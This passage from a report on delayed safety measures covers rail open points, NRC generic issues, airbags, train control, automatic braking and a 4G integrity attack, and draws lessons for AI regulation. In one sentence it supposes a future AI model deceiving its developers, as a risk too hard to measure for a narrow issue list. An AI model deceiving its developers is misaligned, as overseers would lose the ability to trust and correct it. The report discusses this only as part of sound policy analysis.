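The 2026 edition also shows how a deadline can weaken between editions. Trains can interfere with the track equipment that detects them, and some countries still have detection equipment that doesn't meet the European specification. The 2023 edition required those countries to register the equipment as a "specific case", a permitted national exception, and to repeal their separate national rules when those cases were published, or by 31 December 2025 at the latest.

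The date passed before the next edition came out in April 2026. The new wording gives countries six months for the repeal, counted from the publication of the specific cases, and sets no final deadline. That edition lists specific cases, so the six months for those apparently ended in October 2026. For any case published later, a delay in publication also delays the deadline for repeal.

Some of the exceptions depend on unfinished work. Trains drop sand on the rails for grip, but too much can insulate the wheels and hide the train from detection equipment. Italy may keep its own limits on sand until Europe has common tests, which the 2026 edition describes as "currently non-existent". The edition sets a goal of removing exceptions of this class before 2040, but gives no date for the tests.

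### The American list of nuclear safety issues

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a list of "generic issues", safety problems that may affect several nuclear plants, as part of a program that Congress requires. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* (NUREG-0933) records what became of each issue and explains how the program works.

Any member of the NRC's staff or the public can propose an issue. It must affect safety, security or the environment at two or more facilities, and it must not be one that another program is already handling. The NRC must be able to solve it with a new or revised rule, policy or guidance. The issue must also be well defined, discrete and technical, and the staff must be able to judge the size of the risk reasonably quickly.

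Those last conditions keep the list manageable, but they would exclude some of the most serious concerns about AI. A missing login check would qualify easily, but the possibility of a future model deceiving its developers probably would not, because nobody can yet measure that risk or define the problem so narrowly. A similar list for AI would need a separate place for dangers that are still poorly understood.

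An accepted issue goes through screening, assessment and then implementation by the office responsible for the rules. At each stage the staff can drop the issue, send it for more research or pass it to another program. They report the outcome to whoever proposed it, and the public can follow progress on a web page. Until 1999 the NRC ranked issues as high, medium, low or drop. It now treats any issue that passes screening and assessment as equivalent to a high-priority one.

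A regulator can write a rule or guidance on a safety issue long before every nuclear plant has dealt with it. The NRC's table of issues that led to "regulatory products" includes updated earthquake estimates and flooding from upstream dam failures. Both led to a formal order, but the table still lists them as open because implementation is unfinished.

#### The duty on new designs

A company that wants the NRC to certify a new reactor design must propose in its application a technical solution for each relevant unresolved safety issue and each relevant medium- or high-priority generic issue (10 CFR 52.47(a)(21)). These issues are listed in the version of NUREG-0933 that was current up to six months before the docket date, when the NRC formally accepts the application for review. A parallel rule covers applications for a combined license to build and run a plant.

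The cutoff gives designers a fixed list of issues to address, so an issue added a week before the docket date does not delay the application. The duty also gives a specific company a reason to work on each problem, which it has to solve only for its own reactor.

New designs often make this easier. Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, calls for metal insulation or a suitable equivalent wherever a broken pipe could tear insulation loose, because metal sheds no fibers that could clog the emergency pumps. An older plant would have to replace its existing insulation.

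The NRC applied this reasoning broadly after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. According to the NRC's *New Reactors*, the Commission concluded in a 1985 policy statement that operating plants needed no further generic action on severe accidents, because their owners had already made many improvements. It still expected new designs to be safer than earlier ones, and later required features such as an extra power source in case a plant loses its normal supply and a second, different system for shutting down the reactor.

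The weakness of this approach was that safety measures had to wait for the next generation of plants. By 1978, the NRC had approved construction of all 104 plants in the brochure's count. Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, the first AP1000 in the United States, entered commercial operation in 2023. A measure that the NRC reserved for new designs in 1985 therefore protected almost no Americans for nearly four decades, except where owners adopted it voluntarily or a separate rule required it.

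#### The test for existing plants

Requiring changes to an existing plant is harder, because the NRC must usually satisfy the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109. A backfit is a new requirement for a plant the NRC has already approved, and it often means a retrofit. Under the rule, the NRC must show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost.

The same measure can be worth its cost in a new plant but not in an old one. Suppose a larger filter prevents harm worth $200,000 a year. In a new plant that will run for 60 years, it costs $1 million and prevents $12 million of harm. In an old plant with 20 years left, the owner has to cut out the existing filter, so installing the larger one costs $8 million, and it prevents only $4 million of harm. Both calculations ignore interest.

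The NRC can skip the cost-benefit test if a plant is breaking an existing requirement, or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. A federal court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it might have let the NRC consider costs when deciding what protection was adequate. The current rule keeps costs out of that decision.

The backfit rule prevents the NRC from ordering expensive work for a trivial benefit, and it gives owners some certainty. But the benefit depends on an estimate of risk, and if that estimate is too low, the rule will block a retrofit that the plants need.

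#### Blocked sumps

A reactor that loses its cooling water through a broken pipe may need replacement water for a long time. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the United States, emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, the pumps switch to the sump, a pit at the bottom of the reactor building where the spilled water collects. A screen over the sump keeps out debris.

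The jet from the broken pipe can tear insulation off nearby equipment. The water carries the fibers to the screen, where they form a mat that lets less and less water through. If the pumps then fail, the reactor can overheat even though the building is full of water.

In 1979, the NRC designated the problem of debris blocking sump screens as Unresolved Safety Issue A-43. Its guidance at the time let designers assume that debris would block half the screen. Research showed that the blockage depended on each plant's insulation and layout, so that assumption could be too optimistic.

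The NRC closed the issue in 1985 with new guidance and a notice to plant owners, Generic Letter 85-22. Owners of future plants were to work out the blockage for their own designs. The NRC's analysis did not support a general retrofit of existing plants, so the letter only recommended the new method to owners replacing insulation.

In July 1992, a safety valve accidentally opened at the Barsebäck nuclear plant in Sweden. The escaping steam stripped insulation from the pipes, and within about an hour the debris had partly clogged the strainers on the emergency pumps. Barsebäck was a boiling water reactor, which has a different layout, but the accident showed that insulation could block a strainer much sooner than engineers had expected.

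The NRC dealt with American boiling water reactors first. In 1996 it asked their owners to fix the problem, and they installed larger strainers. The same year, it reopened the question it had closed 11 years earlier as Generic Safety Issue 191, which covered debris in the sumps of pressurized water reactors.

Interim protection took another seven years. In June 2003 the NRC asked owners, in Bulletin 2003-01, either to confirm that their sumps would work or to describe temporary measures, such as training operators to recognize a clogged screen, cleaning the reactor building more thoroughly or arranging to refill the storage tank. These measures cost little compared with rebuilding a sump, and the NRC could presumably have asked for most of them much earlier.

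The NRC followed with Generic Letter 2004-02 in September 2004, asking owners to finish any necessary changes by the end of 2007. The letter relied on an existing rule that emergency systems must be able to cool the reactor for the long term. The NRC therefore treated the problem as a matter of compliance and didn't have to show again that the benefits justified the cost.

Owners installed much larger strainers, though some needed deadline extensions. Tests revealed new problems, such as chemicals in the water that made debris clog the strainers more tightly. The NRC closed Issue 191 in July 2019, 40 years after it first listed the problem, and reviews of individual plants continued after that.

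The United States had about 69 pressurized water reactors in 2004. If it had about that many throughout the 22 years between the first closure and the 2007 deadline, the total exposure was about 1,500 reactor-years. No American plant had a large pipe break in that time, so nobody knows how many of the old sumps would have failed.

The NRC had studied the problem, published its reasoning and changed the guidance for new plants, so its 1985 decision was not necessarily careless. But it closed the issue based on a risk estimate and reconsidered only after an accident abroad. A regulator that decides against a retrofit could reduce the danger of waiting for an accident by naming in advance the evidence that would reopen the question, such as a clogged strainer at any plant in the world.

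#### The proposed rewrite

In 2026, after an executive order from President Trump, the NRC proposed a wholesale revision of its reactor rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The proposal's summary of major provisions lists no change to the duty to address generic issues in a new design. But the proposal would simplify what construction permit applications must contain and make matching changes to Part 52, which contains that duty, so the final wording could still affect it.

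The proposal would also set thresholds for the changes the NRC can demand in a certified design during construction and operation. Higher thresholds would give builders more certainty, since a late change to a half-built reactor can be extremely expensive. They would also make the application stage more important, because a safety issue the designers missed would be harder to fix afterward. The NRC expects the whole package to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

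### Provisional documents at ISO and IEC

ISO shares its system of provisional documents with its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They use three main types, with different permitted lifetimes:

- **Technical Report:** It gives information and contains no requirements. It has no fixed lifetime.
- **Technical Specification:** It can contain requirements, even if the members do not yet agree on a full standard. The committee reviews it within three years, and ISO recommends a maximum life of six.
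- **Publicly Available Specification:** It meets an urgent need. It lasts up to three years at ISO or two at IEC, and the committee can extend it once for the same period.

These limits do not guarantee that a better text will follow. If a Publicly Available Specification reaches its limit and the members still disagree, the committee may withdraw it, leaving companies with less guidance than before. The limit restricts how long the document can last but does not require anyone to adopt the missing safety measure.

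#### AI in safety functions

The work on AI and functional safety shows how a subject can move from one type of document to another. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system, such as the patient-lifting robot's pressure sensor, responding correctly. The main general standard, IEC 61508, predates modern AI. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety levels.

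ISO/IEC TR 5469, a Technical Report published in January 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to Class I technology. They cannot fully apply those standards to Class II, but they can identify other methods to compensate. For Class III, they know of no adequate set of methods.

The report also considers what the AI does. Suppose the lifting robot used a neural network to judge from camera images whether its arms were pressing too hard. If the network alone decides when to stop the arms, its mistakes can directly injure a patient. If it only helps engineers design an ordinary pressure sensor, they can check the sensor before anyone uses it. The network might therefore need much stronger evidence in the first role than in the second.

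This gives engineers a common way to describe the problem, but a Technical Report cannot require anything. A company could use a Class III network to control the robot's arms without violating the report. In the meantime, protection comes from the older standards, product law and the company's own caution.

The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a Technical Specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, all still in draft in 2025. It would be an advance because a customer or regulator could demand compliance with the requirements. It would still not be a full International Standard, and companies would have to follow it only if a law or contract required it.

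### Comparing the three systems

The table compares how the three systems treat an unfinished measure.

| Question | EU open points | NRC generic issues | ISO and IEC provisional documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the gap listed publicly? | Yes, in an annex to the specification | Yes, on a web page and in NUREG-0933 | Partly: the document's type shows that it is provisional, but it need not list what is missing |
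| Who owns the gap? | The Commission and the railway agency | The NRC, and each applicant for its own new design | The committee that wrote the document |
| What protects people meanwhile? | National rules | Existing rules and any temporary measures | Older standards, product law and companies' own choices |
| Is there a date? | For reporting national rules, but not for closing the point | None for closing the issue; applicants must address it in each new design | For reviewing or withdrawing some documents, but not for closing the gap |
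| Who confirms closure? | The Commission, by adopting a new edition | The NRC | The members, by approving a new document |

None of the three sets a general deadline for finishing the measure itself, understandably, since a committee cannot promise to solve a technical problem by a certain day. But a regulator can set a date for a step it controls. For example, the EU could require the Commission to choose a provisional reliability figure after two editions or explain publicly why a single figure would be a mistake.

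The rail system has the best interim protection on paper. Each country has to report its rule, how to check compliance and who does the checking, so a train builder knows what to do while the European experts are still working. This depends on national governments having their own railway expertise. Few governments have comparable expertise in the most advanced AI models, so an open point in an AI standard might have no competent national rule to fill it.

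The text of a rule cannot show whether anyone obeys it. The Commission opened 13 proceedings against countries that had not fully reported how they put the rail directive into national law, and had closed 12 of them by May 2025. Someone who read only the directive would learn of the duty but not of these proceedings. The text also cannot show whether a measure works. Engineers could exactly follow the clear, official assumption that a screen would be half blocked, and the reactor could still be left without cooling.

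The people who decide that a measure is finished can also have an interest in declaring success. The NRC both managed Issue A-43 and decided when it was finished. At ISO and IEC, the experts who draft a document often come from the companies that will use it, although national members vote on the result. A better check would be for someone outside the process to test the product after the measure is in place, as happened when strainer tests revealed the chemical problem.

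The NRC's duty on new designs may be the most useful precedent for AI because AI developers replace their products quickly, while the nuclear industry took decades to reach its next generation. If a regulator applied the same six-month cutoff to new AI models, a developer working at the 2025 rate in Segreto's count might release one or two more before it had to address a newly listed issue.

AI rules that copy this duty would also need a regulator with the power to reject poor solutions and a limit on how many times a developer can carry the same issue forward. The NRC can refuse to certify a reactor if the proposed solution is poor, whereas an AI developer that follows only its own safety framework judges its own proposal. Frequent releases also make it easy for a developer to resubmit the same weak solution.

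## Accident records from car airbags and train control

American car and train accident records give some idea of how many people die while a safety measure is delayed, because investigators examine serious crashes individually and can often judge whether a missing device would have changed the outcome. They also counted the deaths that airbags caused.

### The dispute over automatic restraints

In 1967, the first version of Standard 208, the federal standard for protecting people in crashes, required only seat belts. Too few people wore them, so regulators turned to automatic restraints, which protect people even if they do nothing. The two types were the airbag and the automatic seat belt, which stays fastened to the door and closes around the occupant.

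The requirement then changed so often that Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices about it. A 1972 rule required automatic restraints in cars built after August 1975. Until then, carmakers could install an interlock that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated the interlock, and in 1974 Congress prohibited any standard that relied on it.

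In 1976, the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, suspended the requirement. He thought the technology was ready but expected the public to resist it, so he proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, considered the trial unnecessary and in 1977 ordered automatic restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by the 1984 model year. NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, estimated that the restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but had lowered its estimate to 9,000 by 1980.

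The order never took effect. In 1981, a new administration delayed it by a year, citing the car industry's economic difficulties, and then rescinded it. NHTSA explained that it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them off. The agency no longer thought the benefit would justify a cost of about $1 billion.

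Insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favor in 1983. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it had never considered simply requiring airbags. Five of them also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Justice White wrote that an agency withdrawing a rule may have to explain itself more fully than one that never acted. A safety measure adopted as a regulation therefore has some legal protection that a promise in an AI developer's own safety framework lacks.

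The Court sent the question back to NHTSA without restoring the deadline, and by then the industry was further from compliance. In October 1982, a year after the rescission, NHTSA reported that carmakers could not practicably comply before September 1985, presumably because they had stopped preparing.

### Phase-in by share of sales

In 1984, the Department of Transportation tried again with a gradual schedule. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 review of the airbag program, carmakers had to put automatic restraints in 10% of their 1987 cars, 25% of 1988 cars and 40% of 1989 cars. The rule covered every car built after 1 September 1989.

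In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), available on FindLaw, the Supreme Court described several reasons the department went slowly. A mix of airbags and automatic belts would show which worked better, and carmakers would have time to solve safety problems and reduce costs. The department also feared a public backlash like the one against the interlock.

Under the rule, the requirement would lapse if two-thirds of the states made people wear seat belts. This made some sense, because NHTSA found that ordinary belts reduced the risk of death by 45%, while airbags reduced drivers' risk by 11%. But only 14% of drivers wore a belt in 1983.

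The phase-in also took away one form of interim protection, because people hurt in cars that the schedule had not yet reached could not sue over a missing airbag. Alexis Geier was seriously injured in 1992 when her 1987 Honda hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving it out. She argued that the federal rule was only a minimum. The Supreme Court ruled against her, five to four. It held that the government had deliberately chosen a gradual mix of devices and that a duty to install airbags at once would conflict with that choice. Lawmakers who phase in an AI safety measure should probably decide explicitly whether a company that follows the schedule is safe from lawsuits.

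Chrysler made driver airbags standard in all its 1990 cars. In 1991, Congress required driver and passenger airbags in all cars built after 1 September 1997, and gave light trucks another year.

### Why the first airbags killed children

An airbag has to inflate in less than 50 milliseconds, before the occupant starts to move forward. The federal test made this harder. Kahane (2006) explains in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* that the bag had to protect an unbelted adult-sized dummy when the car hit a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour. The test reflected conditions in the early 1980s, when fewer than 15% of occupants wore belts. Some carmakers met it with bags that burst out at very high pressure, which could kill anyone within two or three inches.

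Infants in rear-facing seats were always close to the passenger airbag. Older children could slide toward it when the driver braked, especially without a belt, and short drivers often sat close to the steering wheel. As a result, airbags killed people in minor crashes they would otherwise have survived.

Regulators had some warning from laboratory tests in the 1970s, which showed that an airbag could injure a child who was too close. But NHTSA concluded in 1980 that, on balance, airbags would give small children "substantial crash protection", with infants as the main exception. The agency warned parents about rear-facing seats in 1991 and confirmed the first death of a child in 1993. By the end of 1995, it had identified 30 people killed by airbags, 13 of them children. Statistics from fatal crashes also showed that airbags increased the overall risk of death for children up to about age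 10.

NHTSA responded with a public campaign, a quick redesign and a slower redesign. The campaign urged parents to put children in the back seat. According to NHTSA, 78% of parents in 1996 thought children aged eight or under could safely ride in front of an airbag, and by 2002 only 18% did. In data from three states, the share of infants and toddlers riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001.

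For the quick redesign, carmakers mostly removed some of the chemical that inflates the bag. They already knew how to do this, but they doubted that a weaker bag would pass the barrier test. In March 1997, NHTSA let them use a gentler test, in which the car slows down over 125 milliseconds. By the start of the 1999 model year, about 99% of new vehicles had qualified under that test. The old standard had therefore been an obstacle to a safer product, and regulators removed that obstacle with a single rule.

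The slower redesign produced "advanced" airbags, which stay off for a child, inflate gently, or track the occupant's movement and stay off if the person is too close. A 2000 rule phased them in starting in September 2003. Kahane says the schedule ended in September 2006, while NHTSA says September 2007.

| Airbag generation | Main feature | Children killed by airbags in minor and moderate crashes |
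|---|---|---|
| First, before the 1998 models | Enough force to stop an unbelted adult | About 350 per billion vehicle-years, 1998–2003 |
| Redesigned, from the 1998 models | Usually lower pressure | About 62 per billion vehicle-years, 1998–2003 |
| Advanced, phased in from 2003 | Adjusts to the occupant or stays off | No confirmed deaths in vehicles certified to the new rule by the end of 2008 |

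The first two rows compare different cars during the same years, so the move to the back seat cannot explain much of the difference. NHTSA had predicted that weaker bags would prevent 44% of these deaths among children aged 1 to 12, but the actual reduction for all children up to 12 was 83%. The agency had also feared that deaths among unbelted adults might rise by up to 16%, but Kahane found no significant change for belted or unbelted adults.

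### Counting lives on both sides

NHTSA calculates the lives that airbags save from the number of people who die in cars that have them. It first estimates the effectiveness of the airbag, *e*, the share of otherwise fatal crashes in which it saves the person. If *D* people die despite their airbags, the number of lives saved is:

$$\text{lives saved} = \frac{D \times e}{1-e}$$

Suppose 890 drivers die in cars with airbags that are 11% effective. Without airbags, 1,000 would have died, so the airbags saved 110.

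On this basis, NHTSA estimated that airbags saved 27,022 people between 1987 and July 2008, including 22,126 drivers. The estimate depends heavily on the effectiveness figure. If airbags were 8% effective, the same number of deaths would imply about 19,000 lives saved.

Investigators counted airbag deaths case by case. They examined medical records and the inside of the car, and included a death only if contact with the airbag killed the person and the crash was otherwise survivable. In practice, a survivable crash was one that changed the car's speed by less than 25 miles an hour. By 2009, the estimate was more than 290 deaths, nearly 90% of them in vehicles built before 1998. The count leaves out people killed by airbags in more severe crashes, because investigators could not easily tell whether they would otherwise have lived.

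Airbags therefore saved roughly 90 people for each person they were known to have killed. A regulator that looked only at these totals would have judged airbags very successful and missed the risk to children. The count of lives saved covers only people over 12 (Glassbrenner 2003), but many of those killed were younger. Kahane examined frontal crashes from 1990 to 2003 and found 351 deaths of children in seats with first-generation airbags. The airbag had caused 146 of them, or about 42%, compared with less than 1% of the deaths among adults.

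### Whether earlier airbags would have saved as many

The 1977 order would have put automatic restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year. The rule that replaced it did so in the 1990 model year, six years later. NHTSA expected the restraints to save 9,000 lives a year once every car had them, so a simple estimate of the deaths caused by the delay is six times that number, or 54,000.

This is almost certainly too high. Carmakers planned to install detachable belts in nearly all their cars, and nobody knows how many people would have kept them attached. Surveys had found that automatic belts more than doubled belt use, but NHTSA pointed out that the cars in those surveys also had interlocks and their buyers were not typical.

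The forecast was also optimistic about airbags. NHTSA now credits frontal airbags with saving more than 50,000 lives over 30 years, or about 1,700 a year. That average includes early years when few cars had them, but it is still far below the forecast 9,000.

Changes in seat belt use make the comparison harder still. According to the agency ratings that Glassbrenner gives, an airbag saves 14 of every 100 unbelted drivers who would otherwise die. Of 100 belted drivers who would have died with neither device, the belt saves 48, and the airbag saves 11% of the other 52, or about 6. An airbag in 1984, when few people wore belts, would therefore have saved more adults in the same crashes than one in 2000. It would probably also have killed more children, since more of them rode unbelted in the front seat.

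The delay did not make the first airbags safe. Researchers had described the danger to children in the 1970s, but carmakers still sold high-pressure bags two decades later, partly because the test gave them an incentive to. If airbags had arrived in 1984, children would probably have died from them earlier, and the problem would probably have been discovered earlier too. The remedy might have taken longer, though. Regulators could accept weaker bags in 1997 because most adults wore belts by then, whereas in 1984 NHTSA might have refused to relax a test that protected the unbelted majority.

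The delay probably led to many deaths, since even the first airbags saved far more people than they killed. By November 1996, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 lives, and it had identified 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag had killed a child. The evidence does not support a precise figure for how many deaths the delay caused.

#### How much use it takes to find a rare harm

General Motors sold up to 10,000 cars with airbags from 1974 to 1976. One of these airbags killed an unbelted child who had slid forward during braking, the same way airbags killed other children in the 1990s. But engineers could have dismissed one death in so small a fleet as bad luck.

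Kahane's figures allow an estimate of how large a trial would have needed to be. From 1990 to 1997, first-generation airbags killed about 887 children per billion vehicle-years. At that rate, 10,000 cars on the road for ten years would produce 0.09 deaths on average, so a trial of that size would usually record none. Coleman's 500,000 cars would have produced about four over the same period, perhaps enough for investigators to notice a pattern. The rate in the 1970s could have been higher because of how children traveled then.

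This supports a gradual phase-in if someone is looking for harm and can change the design before the next stage. The 1984 schedule only partly met the first condition, because most carmakers used the early years to install automatic belts and engineers learned little about passenger airbags. By the time it was clear that airbags were killing children, millions of cars had the same problem. NHTSA notes that replacing the cars on the road can take decades, and the three deaths it confirmed in 2007 and 2008 all involved older designs.

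An AI safety measure could fail in a similar way. For example, a filter that worked well in English could wrongly block urgent medical questions in a language its developers had rarely tested. A developer can often correct a model on its own servers much faster than a carmaker can replace an airbag. But the developer has to find the problem first, and NHTSA had the advantage of a national census of fatal crashes and a team that could visit the wreck.

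### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) slows or stops a train when its driver fails to. An onboard computer receives speed limits and track permissions by radio, compares them with the train's position and speed, and brakes the train if necessary. Route Fifty's *Decade-Old Rail Safety Measure Will Take Longer to Implement* (2018) lists four kinds of accident that PTC is meant to prevent: collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering a work zone, and trains passing through a switch in the wrong position.

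In September 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Within weeks, Congress passed a law that required positive train control (PTC) on much of the American rail network by the end of 2015.

#### Why the railroads were late

*Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that almost all the railroads were retrofitting PTC to their existing infrastructure. Some of the components were still under development when Congress set the deadline. Railroads also needed thousands of radio antennas, and federal regulators halted their construction for about a year while deciding how to protect historic and tribal sites.

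Each railroad also depended on others. GAO's *Positive Train Control*, an audit from September 2015, found that 20 of 29 railroads expected to finish one to five years late. Only five expected to have the system working on their own tracks by the deadline, and even they might not be able to use it fully, because other railroads' trains also ran on those tracks. A carmaker can install airbags without waiting for its competitors, but a safety system that has to work across many companies may not be finished until the slowest of them is ready. Safety measures for AI agents that exchange messages with other companies' agents could be delayed in the same way.

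By 2015, Congress had little practical choice but to extend the deadline for railroads to install positive train control (PTC). Railroads warned that they would probably have to shut down traffic on major routes if the deadline stayed, according to Metro Magazine's *GAO rail operators years behind schedule implementing PTC*. In October 2015, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. The chairman of a U.S. Senate hearing later recalled reports at the time that no railroad could meet the original date.

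The new law allowed a further extension to 2020 only for railroads that met certain conditions, such as having installed all the hardware. According to GAO, the regulator had to grant the extension to any railroad that qualified. These rules gave railroads a reason to make progress even if they could not finish, and left less room for lobbying over individual cases.

Progress was still slow. In early 2018, PTC was operating on 45% of the track owned by freight railroads and 24% of the track owned by passenger railroads, according to Insurance Journal (2018). In June, about half of the 40 railroads involved were still installing equipment, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2018). Fleming (2018), in *Positive Train Control*, GAO's testimony to the Senate, said many commuter railroads still had significant work to do and identified ways the federal government could help. The railroads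 completed the system in December 2020, 12 years after the law passed.

#### The accidents in the meantime

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, concluded that positive train control would have prevented several crashes during those years. The deadliest was in Philadelphia in May 2015, when an Amtrak train derailed after entering a curve at 106 miles an hour, more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people.

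The extension did not cause these deaths, since the crash came seven months before the original deadline. An older, cheaper signaling system might have prevented them. It already forced southbound trains to slow down for the same curve, but Amtrak had not set it up for northbound trains. After the crash, the federal regulator ordered Amtrak to do so, and the work took a few days. The plan to install a better system later may have made this fix seem less urgent.

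Insurance Journal reports that the investigators also concluded that crashes in Washington State and South Carolina were preventable. Both happened between the original deadline and the new one, and they killed five people in total. Each crash shows a different problem with the transition.

In December 2017, a passenger train in Washington State took a 30-mile-an-hour curve at nearly 80. It was the first day of service on a new route, where PTC was not yet working. The operators could have kept using the old route until PTC was working, so holding back the new product was a realistic choice in this case.

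In February 2018, a passenger train in South Carolina went through a switch in the wrong position and hit a parked freight train. The railroad had turned off the signals in the area so that workers could install positive train control (PTC), and dispatchers were directing trains by voice. An earlier deadline would have meant an earlier signal shutdown, with much the same danger. The railroad needed stronger protection during the work, such as requiring trains to approach switches slowly.

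Judgments about these crashes are more reliable than the early forecasts for airbags because PTC has a narrow task and investigators knew how fast each train was going and where it should have stopped. They still had to assume that the system would have been switched on and working. Europe's unfinished reliability requirement for train protection suggests that this is a significant assumption for an early version.

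Otherwise, the interim protection was mostly rules and training. Soon after the Chatsworth crash, for example, the federal regulator restricted train crews' use of mobile phones. This addressed the cause of that crash, but it could not stop a train whose driver had lost track of where he was, as happened in Philadelphia.

### Automatic emergency braking

The same questions now apply to automatic emergency braking, which slows or stops a car that is about to hit something when the driver has not reacted. It began as a voluntary measure. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to put it on at least 95% of their lighter vehicles by 2023, and to include heavier pickups and vans by 2026. IIHS, an insurance industry institute, helped arrange the promise. Its *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 have kept it.

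The test for the voluntary systems is easy. A car can pass by slowing down by 10 miles an hour in either of two runs, one at 12 miles an hour and one at 25. Many current systems do much better than the promise requires.

A federal standard, FMVSS 127, is far stricter. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) traces its history. Congress ordered a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. New cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Most carmakers have to comply by September 2029, and small ones by September 2030. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

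The industry asked for changes and received minor ones in November 2024. Its trade association sued in January 2025, and the new administration soon froze pending rules. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delayed the effective date of the November changes. The 2029 deadline stayed in place, and the court put the lawsuit on hold.

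On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 and the one for small manufacturers to September 2032. The change is not final, despite the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is officially published, and as of early December 2026, the legal deadline is still September 2029.

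NHTSA argues that the technology has improved less than the agency expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that a safety group that had also opposed the delay to crash recorders called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group found the decision especially hard to understand because the same department is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

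If the estimate of 360 lives applies once every car complies, delaying the standard by two years would result in about 720 more deaths over the lifetime of the new cars sold during the delay. This assumes that carmakers could have met the standard in 2029 and that the systems would have worked as well as NHTSA expected. Existing voluntary systems will prevent some crashes in the meantime, although the estimate presumably already accounts for many of them.

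The airbag record is a reason to look for harm before the deadline as well. A car that brakes hard for no reason on a fast road could be hit from behind. NHTSA is asking for data on such braking, which may show whether a delay would make the systems safer. But the proposal would delay the whole standard, even though the problems it describes are mainly at high speed and in low light. The agency could instead keep the 2029 date for the tests that current cars can reliably pass and move only the harder ones to 2031.

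## Attack experiments and the data protection missing from 4G and 5G

A missing security measure leaves much less evidence than a missing airbag, and the victim of an attack may never notice it. Researchers therefore attack vulnerable systems under controlled conditions to find out what the missing measure would have prevented. In one well-documented case, the designers of 4G mobile networks left out a check on users' data. The designers of 5G added the check in stages, and operators can still leave it switched off.

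### Why encryption is not enough

Encryption hides the contents of a message. Integrity protection reveals whether anyone has altered the message in transit, as Rupprecht (2020) explains in *The importance of integrity protection*. If a network encrypts data but doesn't protect its integrity, an attacker may be able to change a message they can't read.

4G encrypts data by combining each bit of the message with a bit from a secret sequence called the keystream. Where the keystream has a 1, the message bit flips, and where it has a 0, the bit stays the same. The recipient has the same keystream and reverses the flips. If an attacker flips one more bit along the way, the same bit comes out wrong after decryption:

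$$(m \oplus k \oplus d) \oplus k = m \oplus d$$

Here *m* is the message, *k* is the keystream, *d* is the attacker's change and ⊕ is the flipping operation. The keystream cancels out, so the attacker does not need to know it. Suppose the attacker knows where the amount €100 appears in an encrypted payment order. In the usual computer code for text, the digits 1 and 9 differ by a single bit, so flipping that bit changes the amount to €900.

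Integrity protection prevents this with a short tag, which the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The recipient repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key has to guess the new tag, and a random guess at a four-byte tag succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

A mobile network carries users' data, such as web pages and videos, and signalling, the messages that set up and manage each connection. Signalling has had integrity protection since 3G, according to *A summary of 3GPP Release 16, 5G phase 2*, by the equipment maker Ericsson. 4G encrypts users' data but does not check it for changes.

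4G's designers deliberately left out this protection to avoid extra load on the radio link, according to Rupprecht, Kohls and colleagues in *Breaking LTE on Layer Two* (2019). In the designers' worst case, the average packet of data was only 45 bytes long, so a four-byte tag would have added 8.9%. The researchers measured web traffic and found an average packet of 634 bytes, for which the tag adds only 0.63%. The designers' assumption may be closer to the truth for voice calls, which use short packets.

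### Two attacks on 4G

The researchers, from Ruhr University Bochum and New York University Abu Dhabi, called their first attack aLTEr. They built a relay that acted as a base station toward the phone and as a phone toward the real network. The relay passed on the signalling unchanged, so the phone and the network verified each other's identity as usual. It then altered the phone's encrypted request to look up a website's address. The request went to a server the researchers controlled, and the phone opened the wrong website.

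The experiment used an ordinary phone with a commercial SIM card on a live commercial network. The radio equipment cost about $2,600. However, the phone sat in a shielding box, which kept the connection stable and prevented the relay from disturbing other customers. Rupprecht and colleagues say an attack outside the laboratory would take considerably more engineering. The attacker would also have to be nearby, probably within about two kilometers. The researchers consider politicians and journalists the most likely targets.

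Integrity protection detects altered data, so it would have stopped aLTEr but not another attack in the same study, which only observed traffic. The researchers could identify with about 90% accuracy which of 50 popular websites a phone was visiting, using only the pattern of its encrypted traffic.

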